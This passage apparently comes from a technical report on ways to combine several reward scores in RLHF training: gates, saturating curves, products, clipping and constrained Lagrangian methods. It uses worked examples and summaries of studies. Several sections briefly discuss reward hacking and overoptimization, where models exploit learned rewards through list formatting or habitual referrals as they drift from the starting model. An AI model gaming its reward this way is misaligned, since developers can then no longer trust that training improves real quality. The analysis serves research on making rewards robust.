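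Another remedy is to keep the failing score in the reward, as the gate at the start of this section does, so that among failing answers the most factual still gets the highest reward. ALARM and Llama 2 both do this. An answer below the threshold still gets its overall score in ALARM and its safety score in Llama 2.

Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within the group before applying their mask. If every answer fails a criterion, the rescaled scores are capped at 0.5, so no answer counts as fully satisfying it. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for example, become 0, 0.25 and 0.5. A useful side effect is that the best of the failing answers can pass the mask and earn a reward, because 0.5 counts as partly satisfied. If all the answers get the same failing score, none earns a reward.

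A question is also uninformative when every answer passes and the other scores are the same. Yu and colleagues therefore sampled eight answers to each question in advance and kept only the questions on which at least one answer got no credit for an essential criterion. This reduced one dataset from 38,870 questions to 9,551. Their filter keeps questions that the model always fails, though a developer could drop those too, or save them until the model has improved.

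### Detector errors at a threshold

A threshold can turn a small error in a score into a large error in the reward. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20% of true sentences, independently of one another, and the developer vetoes any answer with a flagged sentence. A wholly true answer of ten sentences passes with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If the developer instead used the share of unflagged sentences as the score, the same answer would score 0.8 on average.

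The veto also favours short answers. A single true sentence passes 80% of the time and an answer with five true sentences passes 33% of the time, so an answer like D has a large advantage over a correct and complete one. Training on this reward would teach the model to say less, even if everything it would otherwise say were true.

The detector still provides some signal in this example. If it also catches 80% of false sentences, an answer with nine true sentences and one false one passes only 2.7% of the time, a quarter as often as the wholly true answer. But the signal is rare and noisy. If just one answer in a GRPO group of eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 regardless of its other qualities, so a false answer that passes is strongly reinforced.

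Allowing up to three flags before the veto applies raises the wholly true answer's pass rate to 88%, but an answer with three false sentences out of ten would then pass 42% of the time, which may be too often for medical advice. Checking each sentence three times and taking the majority verdict would cut false flags from 20% to about 10%, and a wholly true answer would then pass the strict veto 33% of the time. This assumes that the three checks make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they use the same model and the same search results.

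Noise also affects thresholds on graded scores. If each grader's error has a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier example, C's scores of 0.7 all stay above 0.5 only about 75% of the time. The veto therefore gives C nothing about a quarter of the time, even though C is the only answer that should pass. A gradual transition reduces this problem. In GEAR's formula, for example, a small change in a parent's score only slightly changes the credit for the dependent criteria. A simpler version increases the credit for relevance and completeness linearly as factuality rises from 0.4 to 0.6. An answer near the threshold then loses part of its credit rather than all, while a clearly false answer still earns little.

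### Scores above the threshold

Some gates stop rewarding the gated score once it passes the threshold. On Llama 2's unflagged prompts, a safety score of 0.2 has the same effect on the reward as a score of 0.9. If a developer requires a factuality of 0.5 and then rewards only relevance and completeness, a true answer gets the same reward as a half-false one that is equally relevant and complete. Training may even lower factuality towards the threshold if guessing makes answers more complete.

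The usual remedy is to keep the gated score in the sum, as in the formulas at the start of this section. This rewards every improvement, but it also lets high scores for relevance and completeness make up for weaker factuality above the threshold. With equal weights and a factuality threshold of 0.5, an answer that scores 0.5 for factuality and 1 for the other two gets a reward of 0.833, while an answer with perfect factuality and 0.7 for the others gets 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would reverse that order, but more groups would then contain no passing answer. A developer can start with a low threshold and raise it as the model improves, as long as the grader is accurate enough to tell an answer at 0.9 from one at 0.8.

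## Saturating curves, products and the weakest score

Raising a threshold makes a gate stricter, but the reward still jumps where a score crosses it. A smooth rule can also favour answers without a serious fault, and it has no jump. One way to build such a rule is to bend each score with a curve and then add up the results:

$$r = w_F\,g(s_F) + w_R\,g(s_R) + w_C\,g(s_C)$$

The curve $g$ is usually steep for low scores and saturates (flattens out) for high ones, so an improvement is worth most where the answer is weakest. Multiplying the scores, or taking the lowest one, also rewards improving the weakest score most.

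The logarithm links these approaches, because adding the logarithms of the scores ranks answers exactly as multiplying the scores does. Curves gentler than the logarithm can also change the result for the tides question. When the square roots of the scores are averaged, C gets 0.837 and A, B and D each get 0.816. Raising every score to any power between 0 and about 0.74 before averaging puts C first, while a power between 0.74 and 1 leaves it last.

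### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues named their curve after the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how satisfaction depends on the amount of a good. More bread always adds some satisfaction, but each loaf adds less than the one before. The next loaf is worth almost nothing to someone with unlimited bread and an enormous amount to someone with none. Maura-Rivero and colleagues turn a score $s$ into

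$$I(s) = \begin{cases} b\,(s - \tau) & \text{if } s \le \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{(1 + s - \tau)^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

When $\gamma = 1$, the second line becomes $\log(1 + s - \tau)$. The threshold $\tau$ marks a satisfactory score, $b$ is the slope below it (the paper writes $\beta$, which this report uses for the KL penalty), and $\gamma$ controls how quickly further gains lose value above it. With $b = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the slope is 2 below the threshold, 1 just above it and 0.5 one unit above it. The formula only partly meets the Inada conditions, because the slope never exceeds $b$, however low the score.

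With these settings and a threshold of 0.5 for the tides question, a score of 1 becomes 0.405, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.182 and a score of 0.2 becomes −0.6. C then averages 0.182, and the other three each average 0.070.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the transformation on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, with $b = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\tau = 0$, and compared the resulting model with one trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, judged the answers. On harmlessness, the model trained with the transformed reward won about 34% of comparisons, lost about 11% and tied 55%, so it won 75% of those that weren't ties. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

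The researchers also published results for many other settings. The table shows win rates against the baseline on the test questions, again without ties.

| Training reward | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full transformation ($b = 2$, $\gamma = 1$) | 75% | 52% |
| Without the steeper slope ($b = 1$, $\gamma = 1$) | 88% | 7% |
| Without the curve ($b = 2$, $\gamma = 0$) | 65% | 60% |
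| Plain sum plus 10 | 66% | 51% |
| Plain sum plus 5 | 47% | 57% |
| Plain sum plus 3 | 75% | 52% |
| Plain sum plus 1 | 47% | 67% |
| Plain sum minus 5 | 67% | 53% |

According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, the model trained without the steeper slope scored 7% for helpfulness because it often dodged questions. This is strange because, with $b = 1$, the transformed harmlessness reward is never steeper than the original, so training should have put less weight on harmlessness, not more.

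In the last five rows, $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, so the formula only subtracts $\tau$ from the score, and these models trained on the plain sum plus a constant. A constant doesn't change which policy is best, but the win rates ranged from 47% to 75% on harmlessness and from 51% to 67% on helpfulness. Adding 3 produced the same win rates as the full transformation. A constant can disturb early training, before the value model has learned to predict it, and ordinary variation between training runs may account for the rest. The experiment therefore gives little reason to attribute the 75% win rate on harmlessness to the curve.

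The researchers tried 24 settings for the harmlessness reward and chose the one with the best average win rate on a validation set. The final test used new questions but the same trained models, so any advantage a model had gained by chance in training would have carried over.

They didn't measure factuality, and one of their examples shows why that matters. A user asked who the actress Suzanne Somers was. The baseline replied that it didn't know much about her, while the transformed model named the sitcom *Three's Company* but said she played Cindy, when she actually played Chrissy. A judge asked only which answer is more helpful might well choose the transformed model's.

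### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had earlier derived a similar curve from an explicit goal. They started from reward models that learn from people's choices between two answers. Such models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

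$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\bigr)$$

Wang and colleagues choose a reference answer for each prompt $x$ and call any other answer good if a person would prefer it to the reference. If the reference has reward $c(x)$, an answer $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$ is good with probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - c(x))$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 2.2 into 90%.

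The goal is a policy that gives the answers the starting model would give if someone kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, this policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. Raising the second factor to the power $1/\beta$ lets the developer decide how strongly to favour good answers. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward $u$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{u/\beta}$, and the two expressions match if

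$$u(x,y) = \log P(\text{good} \mid x,y) = \log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y) - c(x)\bigr)$$

With several reward models, an answer should be good on every dimension. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgement on each dimension is independent of the others. The probabilities then multiply, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\bigl(r_i(x,y) - c_i(x)\bigr) = \log P(\text{good on every dimension} \mid x,y)$$

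Real judgements only roughly satisfy the independence assumption and the Bradley–Terry formula, so in practice the sum approximates this log-probability.

Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 90% of the time on both of two dimensions with one that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Adding the original rewards scores the two answers equally, because it is equivalent to multiplying each answer's odds of beating the reference on the two dimensions. The first answer's odds are 9 to 1 on both, and the second's are 0.82 to 1 and 99 to 1, so both products are about 81. Adding the transformed rewards multiplies the probabilities instead, giving 0.81 and 0.45, so at $\beta = 1$ training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. Odds can grow without limit, so an excellent score on one dimension can make up for almost any score on another, but a probability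 can't exceed 1, which limits this compensation.

The transformation also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already good. Suppose two answers beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With the original reward and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is about 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't tell the two answers apart reliably, so the smaller factor seems more sensible.

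### How the reference answer replaces the weights

The log-sigmoid curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1 far below the reference and almost flat far above it, so the reference determines which improvements noticeably raise the reward. If the reference is too low, nearly every answer lies on the flat part and the model gains little by improving. Setting it too high puts every answer on the straight part, and the rule becomes a plain sum. Wang and colleagues don't weight the transformed rewards. A developer who wants to emphasize helpfulness raises the helpfulness reference instead.

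For harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, no stock reply could serve as the reference, so they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards for each prompt. They built the estimator from 64 sampled answers per training prompt. When they combined the two rewards in reinforcement learning, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because doing well on both is harder.

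The reference has to depend on the prompt, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change how its answers compare. A Bradley–Terry reward of 1 can therefore mean a good answer to one question and a poor answer to another. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed reference of 0 for every prompt, results were worse than with the original reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0 and considered its simplicity an advantage, but Wang and colleagues' result suggests it is a weakness. The problem is smaller for a claim checker's precision, because 0.7 means that 70% of claims are supported for any question.

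In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. An answer counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both dimensions, according to a larger reward model that they hadn't used in training. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine ordinary weighted sums, each with a different weight. The transformed sum produced more successes at every distance from the starting model. Close to the starting model, where reward hacking was rare, the gain probably came from requiring both qualities at once. Further away, the weighted sum's success rate fell as reward hacking increased, and the gap widened.

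In separate runs that each used one reward, the transformation also made models less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to see a doctor, lawyer or other professional, two habits that raised the original rewards.

This is better evidence for a saturating curve than the Gemma experiment, because the advantage held across many penalty strengths and also appeared without training, when the researchers sampled up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. But the measure of success favoured the transformed sum. It counted answers that beat a reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which is almost exactly what the transformed sum rewards. A developer willing to trade some harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness might have preferred the weighted sum's answers.

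### Clipping scores to a common range

A developer can also clip extreme scores, replacing any score outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method of this kind for rubrics. Its judge model scores an answer on each criterion by the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". The judge gives much more confident verdicts on some criteria than on others, and those criteria have more influence on the average even when all the weights are equal.

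Fan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, and it made the rankings worse. They used the true labels to rescale each criterion so that answers meeting it averaged 1 and all others averaged 0. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups in which the reward ranked every answer correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This is partly because stretching the scores of a criterion the judge can barely assess also magnifies the errors in those scores.

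Their own method, Dual-Center Clipping, works on a group of answers to the same prompt. It sorts all the scores in the group, across answers and criteria, and splits them into a low and a high cluster so that the scores lie as close as possible to their cluster's median. It then clips every score to the range between the two medians. Suppose the scores are −12, −3, −2, −1, 4, 5, 6 and 20. The best split falls between −1 and 4, and the medians are −2.5 and 5.5. The method raises −12 and −3 to −2.5, lowers 6 and 20 to 5.5, and leaves the other four unchanged. An answer's reward is the average of its clipped scores.

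Fan and colleagues compared clipping with four other ways of treating the same scores before averaging. The table shows the percentage of groups that each method put entirely in the right order.

| Treatment of the scores | PointRubric, Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6, Mistral-7B | PointRubric, Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
| Yes/no verdicts | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
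| Probabilities (sigmoid) | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 |
| Rankings only (RLVR²) | 66.0 | 13.8 | 84.7 | 38.8 |
| Clipping | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |

Yes/no verdicts did badly mainly because they produced many ties. The sigmoid had the same problem to a lesser degree, pushing 23 of 24 scores in one group very close to 0 or 1. Clipping was best in all four columns, though sometimes by a tiny margin. On a separate PointRubric test set with Qwen as the judge, it scored 81.0%, compared with 81.6% for the untreated scores. Using a better judge made more difference than any treatment except yes/no verdicts.

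The advantage was clearer in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks, using three random seeds per method, and tested it on the WritingBench benchmark. The model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training with the untreated scores, 48.5 with the sigmoid and 52.2 with clipping. The standard deviation of the overall scores across seeds was below 0.5, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

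Clipping solves a different problem from the log-sigmoid curve. Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking by how many criteria each answer satisfies, so a success on one criterion fully makes up for a failure on another. Clipping helps the reward reflect that count when scores are uneven. It also limits how much a single failure can lower the reward, whereas the log-sigmoid curve keeps falling as a score gets worse. In a rubric with one criterion for a correct drug dose and nine for style, clipping would stop a confident verdict on the dose from outweighing the other nine.

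### Products, means and the minimum

Multiplying scores or taking the lowest one makes it harder for an answer's strengths to make up for a serious fault. The table applies several rules to the tides question. The last column shows the probability that the best policy gives to C when all four answers start at 25% and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Rule | A, B and D | C | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (equal weights) | 0.733 | 0.700 | 19% |
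| Geometric mean | 0.585 | 0.700 | 51% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.429 | 0.700 | 83% |
| Product | 0.200 | 0.343 | 58% |
| Minimum | 0.200 | 0.700 | 98% |

The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product, so it ranks answers in the same order as the product but spaces the rewards differently. The harmonic mean, which F1 at K uses to combine precision and recall, is stricter than the geometric mean. The minimum is the strictest rule in the table.

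A product still allows one score to compensate for another, but in proportion. Doubling one score offsets halving another, so an answer with a factuality of 0.25 and a relevance of 1 earns the same reward as one with 0.5 for each. A gain in one score also raises the product more when the other scores are high. In answer A, a fall of 0.1 in factuality lowers the product by 0.1, while the same fall in relevance lowers it by only 0.02. The minimum rewards only improvements in the lowest score.

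Wang and colleagues' idea of a good answer helps explain when each rule makes sense. Suppose each score is the share of readers who would accept the answer on that dimension, so 30% reject C on each one. If these judgements are independent, the share who accept C on all three is the product, 34%. If readers differ only in how strict they are, the same 30% reject C on every dimension and 70% accept it, which is the minimum score. If no reader has more than one objection, only 10% accept C, while 20% accept A. The share who accept an answer is then the sum of its scores minus 2, so the equal-weight sum gives the right ranking.

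Researchers were using such rules for generated text before chatbots became common. In *Summarize-then-Answer*, Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) trained a model to condense several paragraphs into a short explanation from which another model could answer a question. Their reward was the geometric mean of several scores, including compression, relevance, grammar and whether the explanation led to the right answer. They chose the geometric mean to work like a logical "and", so a zero on any score made the whole reward zero. Some scores, such as whether the explanation contained the correct answer, could only be 0 or 1, and these acted as vetoes.

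### C-MORAL's comparison of means

One of the clearest direct comparisons between an arithmetic and a geometric mean comes from chemistry. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter language models to modify molecules for drug design. The model receives a molecule and an instruction to improve some properties, for example by making it less toxic to the heart, while keeping others stable. The main measure was the share of molecules for which the model did both. Software predicted the properties, and nobody made the molecules in a laboratory.

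The table shows results for a Mistral-based model. Similarity measures how much of the original molecule's structure remains, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training with GRPO | Success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean of rescaled scores | 48.9% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse than it was before. Gao and colleagues think the training improved the easy properties while making the others worse. The rescaling in the last row passes each property's score through a sigmoid curve centred on its target, so all the scores lie between 0 and 1.

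Differences in units may explain part of the arithmetic mean's failure. The properties have very different scales, and multiplying one by 10 can change how a sum ranks the molecules, but not how a product ranks them. Gao and colleagues didn't report the arithmetic mean of the rescaled scores, which would have shown how much of the gap disappears once the units match.

They also tested a soft minimum, which replaces the lowest score with a smooth approximation:

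$$m = -\log \sum_i e^{-s_i}$$

The lowest score has the most influence, but the others still count. In answer A, a small gain in factuality raises $m$ about 2.2 times as much as the same gain in relevance. Gao and colleagues applied this formula after standardizing each property separately within the group of sampled molecules. Success rose from 9.5% with a plain sum to 37.3% with the soft minimum, and to 47.0% when the scores were also rescaled.

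These gains may not carry over to factual answers. A molecule fails the task if any one property misses its target, so doing well on the other properties can't make up for it. But a slightly incomplete answer may still be useful to a reader.

### Safe completions: helpfulness times safety

OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward for safety-related prompts that multiplies helpfulness $h$ by safety $s$:

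$$r = h \cdot s$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a borderline answer. An answer can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

Suppose a user asks for the exact electrical settings to ignite a firework charge from a distance. A detailed answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a general answer about standards and licensed technicians 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal 0.1 and 1. The products are 0.09, 0.6 and 0.1, so training strongly favours the general answer. But the detailed answer scores almost as high as the bare refusal, and would score higher if its safety score were 0.2. Multiplying scores rules out an answer completely only when one of them is exactly zero.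 Rewarding helpful refusals reduces this problem by raising the score of the safe alternatives.

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two similar models, one with this method and one with OpenAI's older approach, which rewards a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old model's. They judged the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%. When the new model gave an unsafe answer, the harm tended to be less serious. Neither model was trained on a weighted sum of the same two scores, so the experiment supports the method as a whole rather than its use of a product in particular.

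*OpenSafeIntent* (2026), an evaluation that keeps the task fixed while changing the apparent intent of the prompt, found that models could look safe on average while behaving inconsistently across versions of the same task. Some changed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase.

### Near-zero scores, shifted scales and grading errors

When scores are multiplied and one is near zero, differences in the others barely change the reward. If an answer has a factuality of 0.05 and a completeness of 1, raising its relevance from 0.2 to 1 adds only 0.04 to the product. With perfect factuality, the same improvement would add 0.8. Some of this reduction is desirable, since relevance matters little in a false answer. But if a model gets nearly everything wrong early in training, it learns little about relevance until its factuality improves.

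The geometric mean and the logarithm are extremely sensitive to small changes near zero. If the other two scores are 1, raising factuality from 0 to 0.05 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.37, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds less than 0.02. A small grading error on a very poor answer can therefore change the reward more than a real improvement to a good answer. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a developer who adds logarithms has to set a minimum score. The minimum determines the largest possible penalty for each score, which is about 3 for a minimum of 0.05 and about 7 for 0.001.

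Products also depend on where a scale starts. Suppose one answer scores 0.5 for factuality and 4 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 4, while another scores 0.9 and 2. Their products are 2.0 and 1.8, so the first ranks higher. On a relevance scale from 1 to 5, the relevance scores would be 5 and 3 and the products 2.5 and 2.7, so the second would rank higher. A weighted sum would rank the two answers the same way on either scale. Negative scores are a bigger problem, because two of them multiply to a positive reward. Raw outputs from reward models are often negative, so a developer has to map them to positive numbers before multiplying them.

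Shifting a score's zero point before multiplying can also be useful. If factuality runs from −1 for false to 1 for true and relevance runs from 0 to 1, their product is 1 for a relevant truth, 0 for anything irrelevant and −1 for a relevant falsehood. These scores match the preferences of the reader who wanted false answers to be irrelevant, which no sum of separately rescaled scores could express.

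Multiplying the scores compounds their grading errors. If a lenient judge overstates all three scores by 10%, the arithmetic mean rises by 10% and the product by 33%. Independent random errors leave the product right on average but make it noisier. If the error in each of C's scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard deviation of the product's error is about 38% of its true value, compared with 12% for the arithmetic mean.

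Short answers are especially vulnerable to such errors. Answer D contains only one claim, so if the claim checker's search misses the evidence for it, D's factuality falls from 1 to 0. Its arithmetic mean then drops from 0.73 to 0.40, while its product, geometric mean and minimum all drop to 0.

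## Requirements on the average answer

A product scores one answer at a time, so a single missed piece of evidence can reduce answer D's reward to zero. Such random errors partly cancel when the requirement applies to the average over many answers. For example, a developer might make answers as relevant and complete as possible while keeping average factuality at 0.9 or above. Unlike a gate, this rule lets an answer fall below 0.9 if other answers score high enough to keep the average there.

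### A weight that adjusts itself

Let $q$ be the average of an answer's relevance and completeness, and let $b$ be the floor on average factuality. The task is then

$$\max_\pi \;\mathbb{E}[q] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{E}[s_F] \ge b$$

To remove the constraint, we add the surplus over the floor to the objective, times a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

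$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[q] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[s_F] - b)$$

The policy is chosen to maximize $L$, and the multiplier $\lambda$ to minimize it. If average factuality is below the floor, the bracket is negative and increasing $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit, so the policy must meet the floor to avoid this. If average factuality is above the floor, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$ and the requirement has no effect.

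Collecting the terms gives

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\,q + \lambda s_F\,] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda b$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so for any fixed multiplier $\lambda$ the reward is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.5 on relevance, 0.5 on completeness and $\lambda$ on factuality. The best policy $\pi_\lambda$ is the starting model's probabilities multiplied by $\exp((q + \lambda s_F)/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to 1.

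*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) works out how $L$ changes with the multiplier when the policy is the best one for each $\lambda$. The slope is the average score minus the floor. Moving $\lambda$ a small step down this slope gives the update

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(b - \mathbb{E}[s_F])\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The weight on factuality rises while the requirement is broken and falls once average factuality exceeds the floor. Raising $\lambda$ never lowers the best policy's average factuality, which changes at a rate equal to the variance of $s_F$ divided by $\beta$ (for a single prompt). In practice, developers update the policy a little, then the multiplier, and repeat.

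The same paper includes a small test with two candidate answers per prompt. It maximized safety while requiring average helpfulness of at least −0.647. The starting policy's average helpfulness was −0.887. The trained policy's was −0.648 on the training data and −0.629 on test data, and its safety score on the training data rose from −1.90 to −1.60.

### A factuality floor for the tides question

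For the tides question, we assume a floor of 0.9, $\beta = 0.1$, a step size of 0.5 and equal starting probabilities. We also assume that training finds the best policy before each change in the multiplier.

| Updates so far | Multiplier | Average factuality | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 16% |
| Many | 0.71 | 0.90 | 8% |

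The final policy gives B and D about 40% of the time each and C 13% of the time. It meets the floor, but about one reader in 13 still receives the false claim that magnetism causes the tides.

The advantage over a fixed weight is that the developer states the requirement in units of factuality. If the relevance and completeness graders started marking out of 10, a fixed factuality weight would be too small, but the multiplier would rise until average factuality was back at 0.9. If the model can't reach the floor, though, the multiplier rises indefinitely, and eventually the other scores hardly matter.

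Without the KL penalty, the right multiplier is exactly 0.5, where the weights are equal and A, B and D tie. Any smaller multiplier selects only A and any larger one only B and D, so average factuality jumps between 0.2 and 1. Meeting the floor exactly requires a mixture that gives A 12.5% of the time. During training, the multiplier can keep oscillating around 0.5, making the policy switch back and forth between A and the other two answers. The requirement may then hold on average over the run but not for the final model.

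### Constrained RLHF

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to stop rewards from rising past the point where they are useful. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers judged overall quality by averaging several other automatic measures of wording and diversity. As either reward rose, quality improved up to a turning point, which they called the proxy point, and then declined. The best pair of values for the two rewards together differed from their separate proxy points, which the researchers attribute to correlation between the rewards.

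They then trained the model to stay as close as possible to its starting version while bringing each reward to its proxy point. The proxy points were floors in one version and exact targets in another. With an exact target, the multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots, which a sum with positive weights never does.

Both versions achieved higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers used as many trial runs to choose those weights as to find the proxy points (ten each). Exact targets worked slightly better than floors by the end, possibly because the floors let the intent reward keep rising. Exact targets also held up better than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long. Moving the targets up or down by 10% reduced quality. These results are encouraging, but the experiment used one small model, two rewards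 and no human judges.

Moskovitz and colleagues squashed the multipliers into a fixed range to keep training stable. They found that too much momentum in the updates kept a multiplier high long after the model had met the corresponding requirement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reused the method, attributes a similar delay to the squashing function and replaces it with clipping.

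Moskovitz and colleagues also acknowledge that the usual guarantees cover only the average of the policies and multipliers over the run, not the final ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that nobody can usefully average a large model's parameters in this way. It instead applies a fixed penalty to average cost only while that cost exceeds its limit. The developer has to choose the size of the penalty in advance. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers but changes the updates to try to guarantee that the final policy converges.

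### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a model to be helpful subject to a limit on harm. Their cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Their first formulation required every answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. They considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

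The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A stricter limit leaves less room for harmful answers but doesn't rule them out, because very harmless answers can make up for a harmful one. For example, if nine answers have a cost of −4.2 each and a tenth has a cost of +7, the average is −3.08, which meets the limit of −3.

Dai and colleagues updated the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive:

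$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\text{average cost} - \text{limit})$$

With their later settings of $\alpha = 0.04$ and a limit of −3, an average cost of −1 raises a multiplier of 1 by about 8%. They estimated the average cost with a moving average over recent answers. They divided the combined update by $1 + \lambda$ so the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness always added to one.

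Training started with Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. After three rounds, human labellers marked 2.45% of the model's answers as harmful, down from 53.08%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which normally corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons. Each round used new human labels, and the last two added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the multiplier alone doesn't account for these gains.

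A comparison with fixed weights is more informative. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven different weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

In theory, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier leads to the same best policy. Either none of the seven weights was close enough to that multiplier, or changing the weight during training helps a network reach that policy. Moskovitz and colleagues suspect the latter and point out that fixing the weights at their ideal values doesn't guarantee convergence.

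### Floors that move during training

In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) developed MOPO, a method for any number of secondary objectives. It works from stored comparisons between answers and needs no reward model. MOPO maximizes the average probability that an answer beats a comparison answer on the main objective, while keeping that average at or above a minimum for every other objective. For fixed multipliers, the best policy again has the exponential form, with a weighted sum of these probabilities in the exponent. MOPO then trains the network to imitate the stored answers, giving more weight to those that this policy favours.

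MOPO applies the floors to deliberately low estimates of the secondary probabilities, because estimates from limited data can be too optimistic. It also resets the floors at regular intervals, to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. If that version won 60% of comparisons on an objective and the fraction is 0.9, the new floor is 54%. The developer does not have to search for suitable floors, but the standard is no longer fixed. If the policy fell to its floor each time, the next two floors would be about 49% and 44%.

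One experiment trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using one score for avoiding hallucinations and another for faithfulness to the post. The table gives both scores, in that order, for three of the five models tested.

| Method | phi-1.5 | OpenChat-v3.5 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiC | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.55, 0.43 | 0.45, 0.41 |
| PARM | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.60, 0.47 | 0.43, 0.42 |
| MODPO | 0.34, 0.35 | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.43, 0.43 |
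| MOPO with multipliers | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.61, 0.49 | 0.48, 0.46 |

RiC puts the desired rewards into the prompt, PARM uses a single reward model for all objectives, and MODPO trains on a weighted sum. MOPO scored highest on OpenChat and Mistral, but PARM was more faithful on phi-1.5. Many of the gaps are small compared with the standard deviations across runs, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.07.

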